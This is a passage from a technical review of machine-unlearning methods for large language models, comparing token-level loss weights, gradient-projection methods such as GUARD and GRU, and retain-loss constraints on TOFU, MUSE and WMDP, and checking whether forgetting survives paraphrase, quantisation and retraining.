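*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes collateral damage to unlearning that penalises every token, including common words the model needs for everything else. Importance weighting tries to avoid this by concentrating on the words that carry the content. Yang and colleagues tested the idea with their hand labels for TOFU's answers, keeping a label when at least half of the four reviewers agreed on it. If $K$ is the set of key tokens in an answer, the weights are

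$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1-c & \text{if } i \in K, \\ c & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad 0 < c < \tfrac12.$$

With the default $c = 0.3$, key tokens get a weight of 0.7 and all others get 0.3. The weights stay fixed throughout the run, so even after a key token's probability has fallen to $10^{-6}$, its loss gradient is still 70% as large as under gradient ascent.

It is unclear how this compares with saturation weighting. According to the text of the paper, saturation weights retained more and importance weights forgot more. The paper's own table of extraction strength shows the reverse on both models:

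| Weight | Phi-1.5, retain (higher is better) | Phi-1.5, forget (lower is better) | Llama-2-7B, retain | Llama-2-7B, forget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Product of the two | 0.171 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

The text is probably right for a long run, because saturation weights shrink over time while fixed weights do not. The table is also plausible for a short run, because a saturation weight with $\tau = 1$ starts at about 0.5 on memorised tokens, close to the average importance weight, and may not have fallen far by the end. The text also describes the product of the two weights as an improvement on either alone, but in the table it improves only retention, and saturation alone produced the most forgetting.

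The ablation by Yüce and colleagues described earlier is better evidence that labels help, but only when combined with a weight that falls as the model's confidence rises. Nobody can label a realistic forget set by hand, so their method learns each token's importance from its interaction with the retain objective.

Yang and colleagues looked for a substitute that needed less compute and was based on token likelihoods, because their ranking had shown that the model tended to have low confidence in key tokens. The ranking covers the whole unlearning run, so it mixes tokens that were hard to predict from the start with tokens whose likelihood unlearning had already lowered.

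On this basis they propose a label-free importance weight, $(1-p)^{\beta}$. Multiplying it by $1-p$ gives a push of $(1-p)^{\beta+1}$ on the token's logit. At $\beta = 1$, the push is 0.0001 for a token with probability 0.99 and 0.998 for a token with probability 0.001. The method therefore starts even more slowly than gradient ascent but pushes just as hard on forgotten tokens. The slow start probably explains why a larger $\beta$ improved retention and weakened forgetting in their tests.

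Low probability is also only a rough guide to how informative a token is. A token can be improbable because it names a prize, or because the writer chose "illustrious" over "prestigious". *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* instead uses the entropy of the model's prediction, and reports that informative tokens tend to have higher entropy than structural ones. However, entropy can also be high where the writer could have used any of several adjectives.

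### SatImp

Yang and colleagues combine the two likelihood-based weights in a method called SatImp:

$$w_i = p^{\beta_1}(1-p)^{\beta_2}.$$

The first factor shrinks for tokens the model has forgotten and the second for tokens it predicts with near certainty. To find the peak, set the derivative of $\log w_i$ to zero:

$$\frac{\beta_1}{p} - \frac{\beta_2}{1-p} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_1+\beta_2}.$$

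With the published values, $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, the weight is largest for tokens with a probability of $5/6$, or about 0.83. Such a token has a loss of only 0.18 nats, and greedy decoding would still reproduce it, although Yang and colleagues describe SatImp as emphasising tokens with a middling loss.

With these values, SatImp's weight is $p^5(1-p)$, the same as the push of weighted gradient ascent at $\alpha = 5$. SatImp's push has one more factor of $1-p$, so it peaks at a slightly lower $p$, $5/7 \approx 0.71$.

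| Confidence $p$ | SatImp weight | SatImp push on the logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.000095 |
| 0.9 | 0.059 | 0.0059 |
| 0.83 | 0.067 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.016 | 0.0078 |
| 0.1 | 0.000009 | 0.000008 |

The two methods differ most in the top two rows. Weighted gradient ascent pushes about 6 times as hard on a token with confidence 0.9 as on one with confidence 0.99, and SatImp pushes about 62 times as hard. Within a memorised answer, SatImp therefore acts first on the tokens the model is slightly less sure of. If these are mostly the key tokens, as the ranking suggests, SatImp takes longer than weighted gradient ascent to start changing ordinary phrasing.

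Despite its name, SatImp uses only the model's confidence. It estimates importance from the same probability that it uses to measure saturation, so a key token and a filler word that both have probability 0.9 get the same weight.

### How well known a fact is

A model can be equally confident in two answers even though one fact appeared in thousands of documents and the other in a handful. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) tests whether this frequency matters by unlearning biographies that appeared often or rarely in the pretraining data. Unlearning worked better on the rare ones across methods. The paper's hypothesis is that a model believes facts more strongly when it has seen them often. *Anatomy of Unlearning* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 28,600 Wikidata facts for studying the same question. It measures a fact's popularity by Wikipedia link counts and by a language model's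 estimate of its salience.

*A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) directly scores how hard each example is to unlearn by measuring how much the model's behaviour on it changes under a small disturbance. Little change suggests that the example is deeply embedded and hard to unlearn. The experiment by Fan and colleagues in which NPO under-forgot the memorised half of the forget set is consistent with this, although it varied only whether the model had seen the answers in fine-tuning.

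A developer could turn any of these scores into weights, but it isn't obvious whether a higher score should mean a larger or smaller weight. Popular facts are harder to remove, so they may need a larger weight, but they are presumably also connected to more of what the model should keep, which is a reason to use a smaller one. Popularity predicts how hard a fact is to remove, but it is at most weak evidence of how much the removal would damage other knowledge, so a scheme that raised the weight on popular facts would need a separate check on retained data.

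TOFU can't settle this question because the model saw all of the benchmark's question-answer pairs equally often during fine-tuning, so no fact is more popular than another.

### Weights from the retain gradient

The remaining methods all use the retain set to measure harm to retained data, which none of the signals so far does. GUARD and GRU estimate this harm from gradients, and a third method uses the retain loss directly.

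Niu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *GUARD*, give each forget answer a score computed at the reference model:

$$a_i = \mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{g}_i$ is the gradient of the answer's prediction loss and $\mathbf{r}$ is the average gradient over the retain set. This is the retaining PG-effect with its sign reversed, so a large positive score means that unlearning the answer would raise the retain loss. The weight falls exponentially with the score:

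$$w_i = n_f\,\frac{e^{-a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-a_j/\tau}}.$$

The factor $n_f$, the number of forget answers, keeps the average weight at 1, so GUARD redistributes the unlearning without reducing the total, whereas NPO's weights redistribute it and also reduce the total. The temperature $\tau$, set to 0.03 in the experiments, controls how much the weights differ.

In the two-parameter example used earlier, the forget gradients are $(2,0)$ and $(1,2)$ and the retain gradient is $(0,1)$. The scores are 0 and 2, and with $\tau = 1$ the weights are 1.76 and 0.24. If the retain gradient were $(1,0)$, the scores would be 2 and 1, and the first answer would get the smaller weight. NPO's weights would be the same in both cases.

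A short expansion shows how much one step gains. When the scores are small compared with $\tau$, each weight is roughly $1-(a_i-\kappa)/\tau$, where $\kappa$ is the average score. A step of gradient ascent raises the retain loss by $\eta\kappa$, and the weighted step raises it by

$$\eta\cdot\frac{1}{n_f}\sum_i w_i a_i \approx \eta\left(\kappa - \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau}\right),$$

with $\sigma^2$ the variance of the scores. The saving is proportional to the variance, so if every answer did the same harm, the weights would all be 1 and GUARD would reduce to gradient ascent.

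Niu and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition under which one weighted step does no more damage per unit of forgetting than a step of gradient ascent. When they checked the condition on random subsamples, it held in 28% of trials on the 10% TOFU task and in 40% on the books portion of MUSE, an unlearning benchmark built from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels. In the other trials the theorem does not apply, though the weighting may still help.

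The analysis assumes that $\kappa$ is positive. It can't be positive at an exact minimum of the fine-tuning loss, because the gradients over the whole training set sum to zero there, so the average forget and retain gradients point in opposite directions or both vanish. The assumption can hold only because fine-tuning stops before it reaches the minimum. This follows from the definitions and isn't in the paper. The weights work as long as the scores vary, but it is awkward that they depend on a retain gradient that is small and partly left over from unfinished training.

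GUARD computes the scores once and reuses the weights for all five epochs, even as training moves the model away from the parameters at which the scores were valid. The scores also depend on the length of $\mathbf{g}_i$, which Niu and colleagues keep on purpose because they think it reflects how difficult an answer is. But this means an answer can score as harmless merely because its gradient is short. The same problem makes the PG-effect plots hard to interpret.

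The main experiment used Llama-2-7B on the 10% TOFU task. ROUGE-L recall is in per cent:

| Method | Retain set | Forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.6 | 98.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Gradient ascent with GUARD | 22.4 | 2.1 |
| NPO | 78.5 | 35.2 |
| NPO with GUARD | 89.3 | 33.8 |

The model unlearned with gradient ascent is still broken, recalling 22% of what it should retain, despite the 124-fold increase highlighted in the paper's abstract. The NPO result is more useful because retention rose by about 11 points with slightly more forgetting, so the gain doesn't come from unlearning less. This is the best evidence so far that choosing answers by estimated harm adds something to a confidence weight. A run with the same GUARD weights shuffled among the answers would make the case stronger, but the main results don't include one.

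On this task, the preparation takes 4,000 gradients, one for each pair in the forget and retain sets. Five epochs of unlearning take 2,000 on the forget set, so the "one-time" computation is considerable. Niu and colleagues reduced it by using a random 20% of the retain set. The loss of retained recall per unit of forgetting was 14.3% with all the retain data, 17.8% with the subset and 31.7% for NPO alone. However, a random fifth of TOFU's retain set is still representative of the rest, and a retain sample that omits whole subjects would be a harder case.

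### Removing the harmful part of the gradient

A weight can only make an answer's gradient longer or shorter. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GRU*, change its direction. (Qizhou Wang of the G-effect paper is among them.) They look for the update closest to the original one that doesn't raise the retain loss, to first order:

$$\min_{\tilde{\mathbf{u}}}\ \lVert\tilde{\mathbf{u}}-\mathbf{u}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \tilde{\mathbf{u}}\cdot\mathbf{r}\ge 0,$$

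where $\mathbf{u}$ is the gradient of any unlearning loss, such as NPO's. If $\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ is already zero or positive, nothing changes. If it is negative, GRU subtracts the part of $\mathbf{u}$ that lies along the retain gradient:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{u}} = \mathbf{u} - \frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{r}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert^2}\,\mathbf{r}.$$

For the two-parameter example, the methods compare as follows, in units of the learning rate:

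| Update | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, equal weights | 3.25 | 1.0 |
| GUARD, $\tau = 1$ | 3.06 | 0.24 |
| GRU | 2.25 | 0 |

The projection removes all the predicted damage and gives up about a third of the forgetting. Niu and colleagues derive the same formula as the best update when the retain loss is not allowed to rise at all, and present GUARD's weights as a soft version of it. But if every forget answer has the same harmful component, GUARD's weights are equal and leave that component in place, while GRU subtracts it.

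GRU recalculates $\mathbf{r}$ at each step from a small batch of retain data. Estimates from single batches are noisy, so it uses a moving average, $\bar{\mathbf{r}}_t = (1-\gamma)\,\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{t-1} + \gamma\,\mathbf{r}_t$, and then clips the corrected gradient. This requires an extra gradient computation per step and a stored average as large as the model, which takes 14 gigabytes for 7 billion parameters at two bytes each.

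Wang and colleagues first measured the conflict between forget and retain gradients that the projection is meant to remove. On the 5% TOFU task, the cosine between the two dropped sharply under both gradient ascent and NPO, and the retain loss rose. With GRU, the cosine and the retain loss stayed stable. In the benchmark runs, they added GRU to five methods on the 5% and 10% tasks and reported gains in both forget quality and model utility throughout. For gradient ascent with Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, log forget quality rose from −16.9 to −3.5, just short of the 0.05 threshold, which is about −3.0 on the log scale. No base method was best in every setting.

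The GRU paper proves that the corrected updates converge to a local optimum of the unlearning loss or get stuck where the unlearning and retention gradients point in exactly opposite directions. The proof assumes a loss with a lower bound, so it covers NPO but not gradient ascent, where GRU made some of its most striking improvements.

The retention guarantee covers a small plain gradient step, but the experiments used AdamW. For example, a step of $(-2, 1)$ is at right angles to a retain gradient of $(1, 2)$, so it leaves the retain loss unchanged to first order. AdamW's first step would instead be close to $(-1, 1)$, which raises the retain loss by one unit.

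Averaging the retain gradient can also hide damage, as it does in the G-effect. In the example used to illustrate that problem, the gradients of two retained questions average to $(0,1)$. GRU's update raises the loss on one question by 1.5 and lowers it on the other by the same amount.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that GRU depends critically on the quality of the retain data, and that the fictitious authors remaining in TOFU don't represent the general knowledge a model should keep. They propose a variant, TRU, for developers with no retain data. TRU fine-tunes the model on one forget example to find the parameter change that would teach it the example. It then corrects this change so that subtracting it does not, to first order, worsen the model's performance on the other forget examples, and subtracts the corrected change to unlearn the example. The other forget examples are also due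 for deletion, but they can stand in for a retain set because they share the language and format of text the model should still handle. On the 10% task with Llama-2-7B, TRU reached a utility of 0.47, compared with 0.29 for NPO without retain data and 0.63 before unlearning.

### A budget for the retain loss

Both gradient methods predict harm before it happens. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, measure it afterwards and adjust. They minimise the forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ subject to a limit on the retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$:

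$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_f(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_r(\theta)\le\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = (1+\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_r(\theta_{\text{ref}}).$$

The developer chooses $\alpha$, the proportion by which the retain loss may rise, and an algorithm finds the retain weight $\lambda$. It first trains with $\lambda$ fixed for some epochs. After that, it updates the weight following every step on the model:

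$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\mathcal{L}_r(\theta)-\varepsilon)\big).$$

This is dual ascent. $\lambda$ grows while the retain loss is over budget, which shifts the updates towards reducing that loss, and shrinks while the loss is under budget. If $\lambda$ reaches zero, the updates target only forgetting. BLADE's rule of raising the retain weight when retained loss passes a limit works on the same principle.

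The controller adds almost no overhead to an ordinary retain term, since it needs only a loss that the run already computes and one extra stored number. But the information it uses is much coarser. A rise in the retain loss doesn't show which forget answer caused it, so the controller adjusts the balance between the two sets and leaves the relative weights within the forget set unchanged.

A proportional budget allows a much smaller absolute rise in loss on memorised data than on ordinary text. A retain set memorised with a probability of 0.99 per token has a loss of 0.01 nats per token, and $\alpha = 0.1$ allows it to rise to 0.011. On ordinary text with a loss of 2 nats, the same $\alpha$ allows a rise of 0.2 nats, or 22% in perplexity. The constraint is also not guaranteed to hold. The theory behind it requires convex losses, and Entesari and colleagues acknowledge that the result may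 not hold for a real network. During training, the retain loss can exceed the limit until $\lambda$ grows large enough to bring it back down.

Their forget loss penalises the squared gap between the largest and average logits, which flattens the model's predictions, instead of using gradient ascent or NPO. On the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-3B, the complete method reached a model utility of 0.68 and a forgetting score of 0.91, compared with 0.51 and 0.68 for NPO. The retrained model's forgetting score was 0.69, so the method goes well beyond removing the forget set's influence, and the unlearned model's answers to forget-set questions were less fluent. The method introduced the new forget loss and the controller together, while the baselines all used $\lambda = 1$, so the comparison doesn't show how much the controller contributed.

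Despite the limit on the retain loss, Llama-2-7B's score on questions about MUSE's retained news articles fell from 0.56 to 0.40, lower than with any of the four baselines. The 13-billion-parameter version's score rose slightly, from 0.43 to 0.45, but gradient ascent with a fixed retain term did marginally better on both retention and forgetting.

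## What the weightings achieve in benchmark comparisons

A benchmark gives each method at least two scores, one for forgetting and one for retention, and often the method that forgets more also retains less. On TOFU, gradient ascent reduces extraction strength (ES) to zero on the forget set and also lowers it on retained data, while NPO leaves both higher. It is hard to tell from these scores which method is better, because a developer could trade retention for forgetting by changing the learning rate or the number of steps. Wang, Han and colleagues, who chose ES after testing metrics, therefore bring all methods to about the same retention before comparing how much each has forgotten.

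### Matching retention by mixing parameters

They average each parameter's values before and after unlearning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{u}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{u}} - \theta_{\text{ref}}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The mixed model is the reference model at $\alpha = 0$ and the unlearned model $\theta_{\text{u}}$ at $\alpha = 1$. On the 5% task, ES scores on both forget and retained data changed smoothly with $\alpha$, and mostly in one direction, for four methods and two models. Wang, Han and colleagues choose the largest $\alpha$ that keeps ES on retained data above a fixed share of its original value, then compare forget-set ES at that point. Finding $\alpha$ requires only evaluations, whereas tuning each method to the same retention would require a new run for every setting. In their tests, the results were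 also too sensitive to the settings for such tuning to work well.

Mixing is a way of stopping a run after it has finished. With plain gradient steps $\mathbf{g}_1, \dots, \mathbf{g}_T$, the two procedures give

$$\theta_{\text{stop}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \eta\sum_{t \le \alpha T} \mathbf{g}_t, \qquad \theta_{\text{mix}} = \theta_{\text{ref}} - \eta\,\alpha\sum_{t \le T} \mathbf{g}_t.$$

The two models would be identical if the gradient never changed. In a real run it does change, and the models differ because mixing shrinks every step equally, while stopping keeps the early steps whole and discards the late ones. If the first ten updates each add one unit of forgetting and the next ten each add one unit of damage, stopping halfway gives ten units of forgetting and no damage, while mixing with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives five units of each. (This comparison is simple algebra and isn't in the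 paper.) Mixing is therefore a poor substitute for stopping when early steps cause most of the forgetting and later ones cause most of the damage.

The matching is also only approximate. Llama-2-7B started with an ES of 0.83 on retained data, and in the main comparison of methods the mixed models ended between 0.70 and 0.79.

### Gradient ascent with a strong retain term

The main TOFU experiments described earlier gave the forget and retain terms equal weight, and gradient ascent collapsed. Wang, Han and colleagues tuned the retain weight $\lambda$ for each method. These are their forget-set ES scores for Llama-2-7B after mixing, with ES on retained data in brackets:

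| Method | 1% task | 5% task | 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.80 (0.83) | 0.77 (0.83) | 0.83 (0.83) |
| Gradient ascent, no retain term | 0.13 (0.75) | 0.70 (0.78) | 0.49 (0.70) |
| Gradient ascent, cross-entropy, $\lambda = 2$ | 0.03 (0.75) | 0.34 (0.74) | 0.10 (0.78) |
| Gradient ascent, KL, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.05 (0.73) | 0.10 (0.72) | 0.28 (0.78) |
| Gradient ascent, KL, stopped early | 0.10 (0.83) | 0.02 (0.79) | 0.22 (0.78) |
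| NPO, $\lambda = 20$ | 0.25 (0.74) | 0.11 (0.72) | 0.37 (0.78) |

Without a retain term, gradient ascent does badly on the 5% task. Scaling its update back far enough to restore retention also restores nearly everything the model was supposed to forget. With a strong retain term, gradient ascent matches or beats NPO on all three tasks, although its weight never falls. Much of NPO's usual advantage on this model seems to disappear once $\lambda$ is large enough. On the smaller Phi-1.5, NPO forgets more than gradient ascent with the KL term on the 1% and 10% tasks and about as much on the 5% task. The scores also vary sharply between tasks in ways that are hard to explain, so small differences mean little.

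The early-stopping row helps test whether a falling weight does more than end a run sooner. On the 5% task, limiting the number of updates before mixing lowered forget-set ES from 0.10 to 0.02 and raised retention from 0.72 to 0.79. This fits the algebra above, since mixing alone can't discard harmful later steps. NPO did worse on both scores, but Wang, Han and colleagues tuned early stopping only for gradient ascent with the KL term, so NPO was compared without it. On the 10% task, early stopping helped much less.

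The reverse of saturation weighting is to update only on the tokens with the largest loss, which the model already finds improbable. On Llama-2-7B, this left much more of the forget set in place, with ES of 0.61, 0.35 and 0.47 on the three tasks. On Phi-1.5, though, it improved both forgetting and retention on the 5% and 10% tasks, although the gain in forgetting on the 10% task was slight. Saturation weighting worked better on the larger model, but these results don't show that it is the right choice for every model.

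### Scores for the newer weights

No matched scores are available for weighted gradient ascent, token-wise NPO or SatImp. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used mixing to choose their hyperparameters but report the scores of the unmixed models, and Yang and colleagues also report unmixed scores. The table gives both groups' results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% task, with the logarithms of forget quality converted back to p-values.

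| Study | Method | ES, retain | ES, forget | Forget quality | Model utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhou and colleagues | Before unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 | $1\times10^{-14}$ | 0.63 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.03 | 0.000 | $4\times10^{-6}$ | 0.00 |
| | NPO | 0.17 | 0.076 | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.53 |
| | Weighted gradient ascent | 0.47 | 0.005 | $8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.64 |
| | Token-wise NPO | 0.50 | 0.016 | $1\times10^{-14}$ | 0.63 |
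| | Weighted token-wise NPO | 0.46 | 0.006 | $5\times10^{-10}$ | 0.64 |
| Yang and colleagues | Before unlearning | 0.85 | 0.85 | $1\times10^{-14}$ | 0.63 |
| | Gradient ascent | 0.21 | 0.000 | $3\times10^{-11}$ | 0.53 |
| | NPO | 0.58 | 0.109 | 0.052 | 0.62 |
| | SimNPO | 0.68 | 0.202 | $1\times10^{-4}$ | 0.61 |
| | Weighted gradient ascent | 0.66 | 0.0002 | $8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.62 |
| | SatImp | 0.69 | 0.003 | $2\times10^{-17}$ | 0.62 |

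When one method is better on both ES scores, the comparison doesn't need matching. Weighted gradient ascent beats NPO on both scores in 11 of 12 comparisons across two studies, two models and three tasks. In the twelfth, it retains 0.004 less. Token-wise NPO also beats ordinary NPO on both scores in every test that Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran. For full removal on TOFU, weighting each token therefore clearly works better than NPO's single weight for a whole answer. The two studies are not fully independent, because they share two authors, and one of them introduced weighted gradient ascent.

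The other differences are mostly trade-offs. SimNPO retained more than NPO on the 5% task but left nearly twice the forget-set ES, and on the 10% task it was worse on both measures. SatImp retained 0.02 more than weighted gradient ascent and forgot very slightly less. That is a small gain for an extra factor in the weight and a second exponent to tune, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that SatImp is sensitive to its settings.

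### Why NPO retained 0.17 in one study and 0.58 in the other

Both groups trained Llama-2-7B for five epochs with batches of 16 and a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$, and their forget scores for NPO are close. NPO retained 0.40 more in the runs by Yang and colleagues, but some of this gap is common to all methods, since gradient ascent and weighted gradient ascent also retained about 0.18 and 0.19 more.

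The published settings for NPO would lead one to expect the opposite. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used $\beta = 0.5$. Yang and colleagues searched lower values, between 0.05 and 0.2, at which the weight falls later and the updates stay closer to gradient ascent. They also searched retain weights of only 0.2 to 0.5 for NPO but used 1 for gradient ascent.

The most likely cause is the type of retain term. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used KL divergence, while Yang and colleagues used cross-entropy. Cross-entropy trains the model to reproduce the retained answers word for word, which is what ES measures, whereas the KL term hardly corrects a model that has become confidently wrong. Other experiments also favored cross-entropy. NPO did best with it in Zhang and colleagues' original tests on the 10% task, and Yüce and colleagues' search for the best settings on TOFU consistently selected it over KL.

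This conflicts with the G-effect analysis, which favoured KL, but that analysis compared gradients during a run, not finished models. Neither group's main results include NPO with both retain terms, so the explanation remains an inference. Differences in the learning-rate schedule and the retention test may also have contributed. Yang and colleagues reduced the learning rate steadily after the first epoch, while Wang, Zhou and colleagues mention only a warm-up. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also measured retention on 400 question-answer pairs held out of the unlearning run. Yang and colleagues describe no such split, and if they tested on pairs used to train with the retain term, that alone would raise their scores.

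Wang, Han and colleagues found that NPO retained 0.72 at a forget-set ES of 0.11 with a retain weight of 20 and mixing. NPO has therefore retained 0.17, 0.58 or 0.72 at roughly the same level of forgetting, depending on the set-up. That range is wider than the gap between any two unlearning methods within either study. A paper that reports NPO as a weak baseline may have tested it in a configuration that performs poorly.

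### Forget quality gives a different ranking

Both studies show the disagreement described earlier between ES and forget quality on the 5% task with Llama-2-7B. NPO leaves more of the forget set extractable than the token-wise weights do but has the best forget quality, which just passes the 0.05 threshold in the tests by Yang and colleagues. SatImp has lower forget quality than the model had before unlearning. Since the number of questions is the same, the lower p-value means SatImp moved the model's truth ratios further from the retrained model's.

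Yang and colleagues believe that SatImp forgets more than the retrained model does, so they consider forget quality a less meaningful measure. This follows if the goal is full removal. If the goal is influence removal, forgetting more than the retrained model is an error, and NPO's weaker forgetting is closer to the target. They also cite NPO's poor forgetting on the hazardous-knowledge benchmark WMDP. But WMDP measures only full removal, so a poor score there isn't evidence against forget quality as a measure of influence removal.

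The reversal also depends on the model. On the 5% task with Phi-1.5, weighted gradient ascent had better forget quality than NPO in both studies, so a token-wise weight doesn't inevitably overshoot. Wang, Zhou and colleagues reported 0.27 for weighted gradient ascent and 0.0004 for NPO, while Yang and colleagues reported 0.04 and 0.00001.

A larger comparison shows how much the best method depends on the goal. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested eight methods on the 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B and gave each 27 hyperparameter trials. Their forgetting score combines ES with three other measures of remaining knowledge, and a higher score means less remains. Their privacy score is based on membership inference attacks, which use a model's probabilities to infer whether a text was in its training data. This score is highest when the attacks work as well on the unlearned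 model as on the retrained one. Their utility score combines TOFU's model utility with a test for gibberish. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three.

| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.68 |
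| Gradient ascent with cross-entropy | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The last column is the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility, calculated here from the rounded scores except for the published 0.87. Leaving out privacy reverses the ranking. Gradient ascent with a retain term, which is last when privacy is included, becomes the best of all eight methods, and the retrained model, the ideal under influence removal, falls below all three methods in the table. Even with privacy included, the retrained model reaches only 0.58, because what it can guess without having seen the forget set lowers its forgetting score. A single overall score therefore combines two goals that no model can fully meet at once.

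Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because measuring privacy requires a retrained model that a real developer wouldn't have. This favours settings that overshoot, so NPO's privacy score of 0.06 may result as much from the tuning as from its weight. SimNPO's settings were chosen the same way, but it still ended close to the retrained model. Dorna and colleagues conclude that developers need to detect when the model's behaviour has returned to its default state and stop unlearning there. No confidence weight does this by itself, because none includes an estimate of the retrained model's confidence.

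### Hazardous knowledge

WMDP is a harder test in one respect, because the model learned the material during its original training rather than from a few thousand short answers. Yang and colleagues ran each method for 125 steps on Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model. They included RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which pushes the model's internal representations of forget-set text towards a random vector. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and guessing would score 25 in every column. MMLU tests retained academic knowledge.

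| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | MMLU (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 64.6 | 39.2 | 58.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.3 | 24.7 |
| NPO | 52.6 | 46.2 | 56.1 |
| SimNPO | 35.2 | 35.6 | 34.2 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 24.7 | 26.2 | 29.6 |
| RMU | 24.8 | 29.6 | 31.9 |
| SatImp | 24.7 | 24.6 | 32.0 |

Weighted gradient ascent and SatImp reduced biology accuracy to chance, but they also destroyed most of the model's general knowledge. Counting only accuracy above chance, weighted gradient ascent kept 14% of the original MMLU score and SatImp 21%. NPO kept 93%, but it also kept 70% of the biology score, and its accuracy on cybersecurity rose. Yang and colleagues describe SatImp's unlearning performance here as exceptional, which is true only of the forgetting.

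The missing retain term probably explains much of the damage. The caption of the results table describes the runs as using "forget-only regularization", which seems to mean that nothing in the loss protected other data. RMU usually has a term that keeps representations of retained text near their original values, but Yang and colleagues omit it from the version they define for this comparison. They had already found on TOFU that token-wise weighting causes severe over-forgetting without a retain term, and the WMDP results suggest that the same happens with knowledge from pretraining.

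The weight formulas may explain why NPO behaved so differently, though nobody seems to have tested this. NPO's weight falls sooner on longer texts, and the WMDP forget set consists of papers and other documents rather than short answers. Suppose each token in a 500-token passage loses 0.05 nats of log-probability, which would lower a token's probability from 0.50 to 0.48, for example. The passage loses 25 nats in total, and at $\beta = 0.1$ its weight drops to 0.15. NPO would almost stop unlearning the passage even though the model still predicts it nearly as well as before. SimNPO divides the passage's log-probability by its length, so at $\beta = 2.5$ and an average token probability of 0.4, the same loss reduces its weight by only about a tenth. Consistent with this explanation, SimNPO caused much more forgetting than NPO and much more damage.

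Weighted gradient ascent has the opposite problem on ordinary text. The model is confident of every token in a memorised TOFU answer, including the facts, but in a scientific paper its most confident predictions are often word endings, grammar and stock phrases, which it needs to answer MMLU questions. With the exponent of 2 that Yang and colleagues give, the method pushes hardest on tokens with a probability of two-thirds and barely pushes on a rare technical term at 0.01. Without a retain term to restore the common tokens, it could reduce biology accuracy to chance by damaging the model's command of English, and the multiple-choice score alone can't distinguish this from a targeted loss of biology.

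### Whether the forgetting lasts

All these weights depend on the model's confidence in a particular answer to a particular prompt, and low confidence in that case doesn't guarantee low confidence under other conditions. Wang, Han and colleagues also computed ES on rephrased answers. On the 5% task with Llama-2-7B, the mixed NPO model kept 14% of its original score on the exact wording and 67% on the rephrased answers, so the wording accounted for much of what NPO removed. Gradient ascent with the KL term kept 12% and 37%, and the version with early stopping kept about 3% of each. In the unmixed results of Wang, Zhou and colleagues, weighted gradient ascent kept about 1% of both scores. This is good evidence that strong token-wise unlearning carries over to paraphrased answers, at least on TOFU.

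Rewording the questions is another way to test unlearning. Dorna and colleagues cite Doshi and Stickland, who found that simple paraphrases of the input raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. Dorna and colleagues also used paraphrased questions in their own comparison, because TOFU otherwise tests a model on the same questions it was trained on, which can inflate its scores. These benchmarks largely omit conversations with several turns. TOFU presents questions one at a time and WMDP uses isolated multiple-choice questions, but in a conversation the earlier turns also affect the model's probabilities.

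Quantising a model can also bring back unlearned material. Quantisation saves memory by storing each parameter with fewer bits, and at four bits a parameter can take only 16 values. Many parameters that unlearning moved only slightly may then round to the same value as before unlearning. Dorna and colleagues quantised models that had been unlearned at a low learning rate, where earlier work had found the strongest effect. They scored each metric by dividing its value before quantisation by its value afterwards, capped at 1. ES scored 0.95, so the models rarely regained the ability to recite answers. The plain probability of the answers scored only 0.60, which means it rose by about two-thirds. The loss weights depend on probability, so a developer who used them to judge how much the model had forgotten would be misled if the model was later quantised.

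Further training is the most severe of these tests. Dorna and colleagues first excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and those that the metric in question did not count as unlearned. They trained the remaining models on the forget set again for one epoch and did the same with a retrained model, which had not seen the material before. They then divided the retrained model's gain by the unlearned model's gain, again capped at 1. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model learned no faster than the retrained one. The result was 0.68 with ES as the measure and 0.43 with the truth ratio. Many of the unlearned models therefore learned the material faster than the retrained model did, which suggests that unlearning had left traces that the ordinary scores didn't detect.

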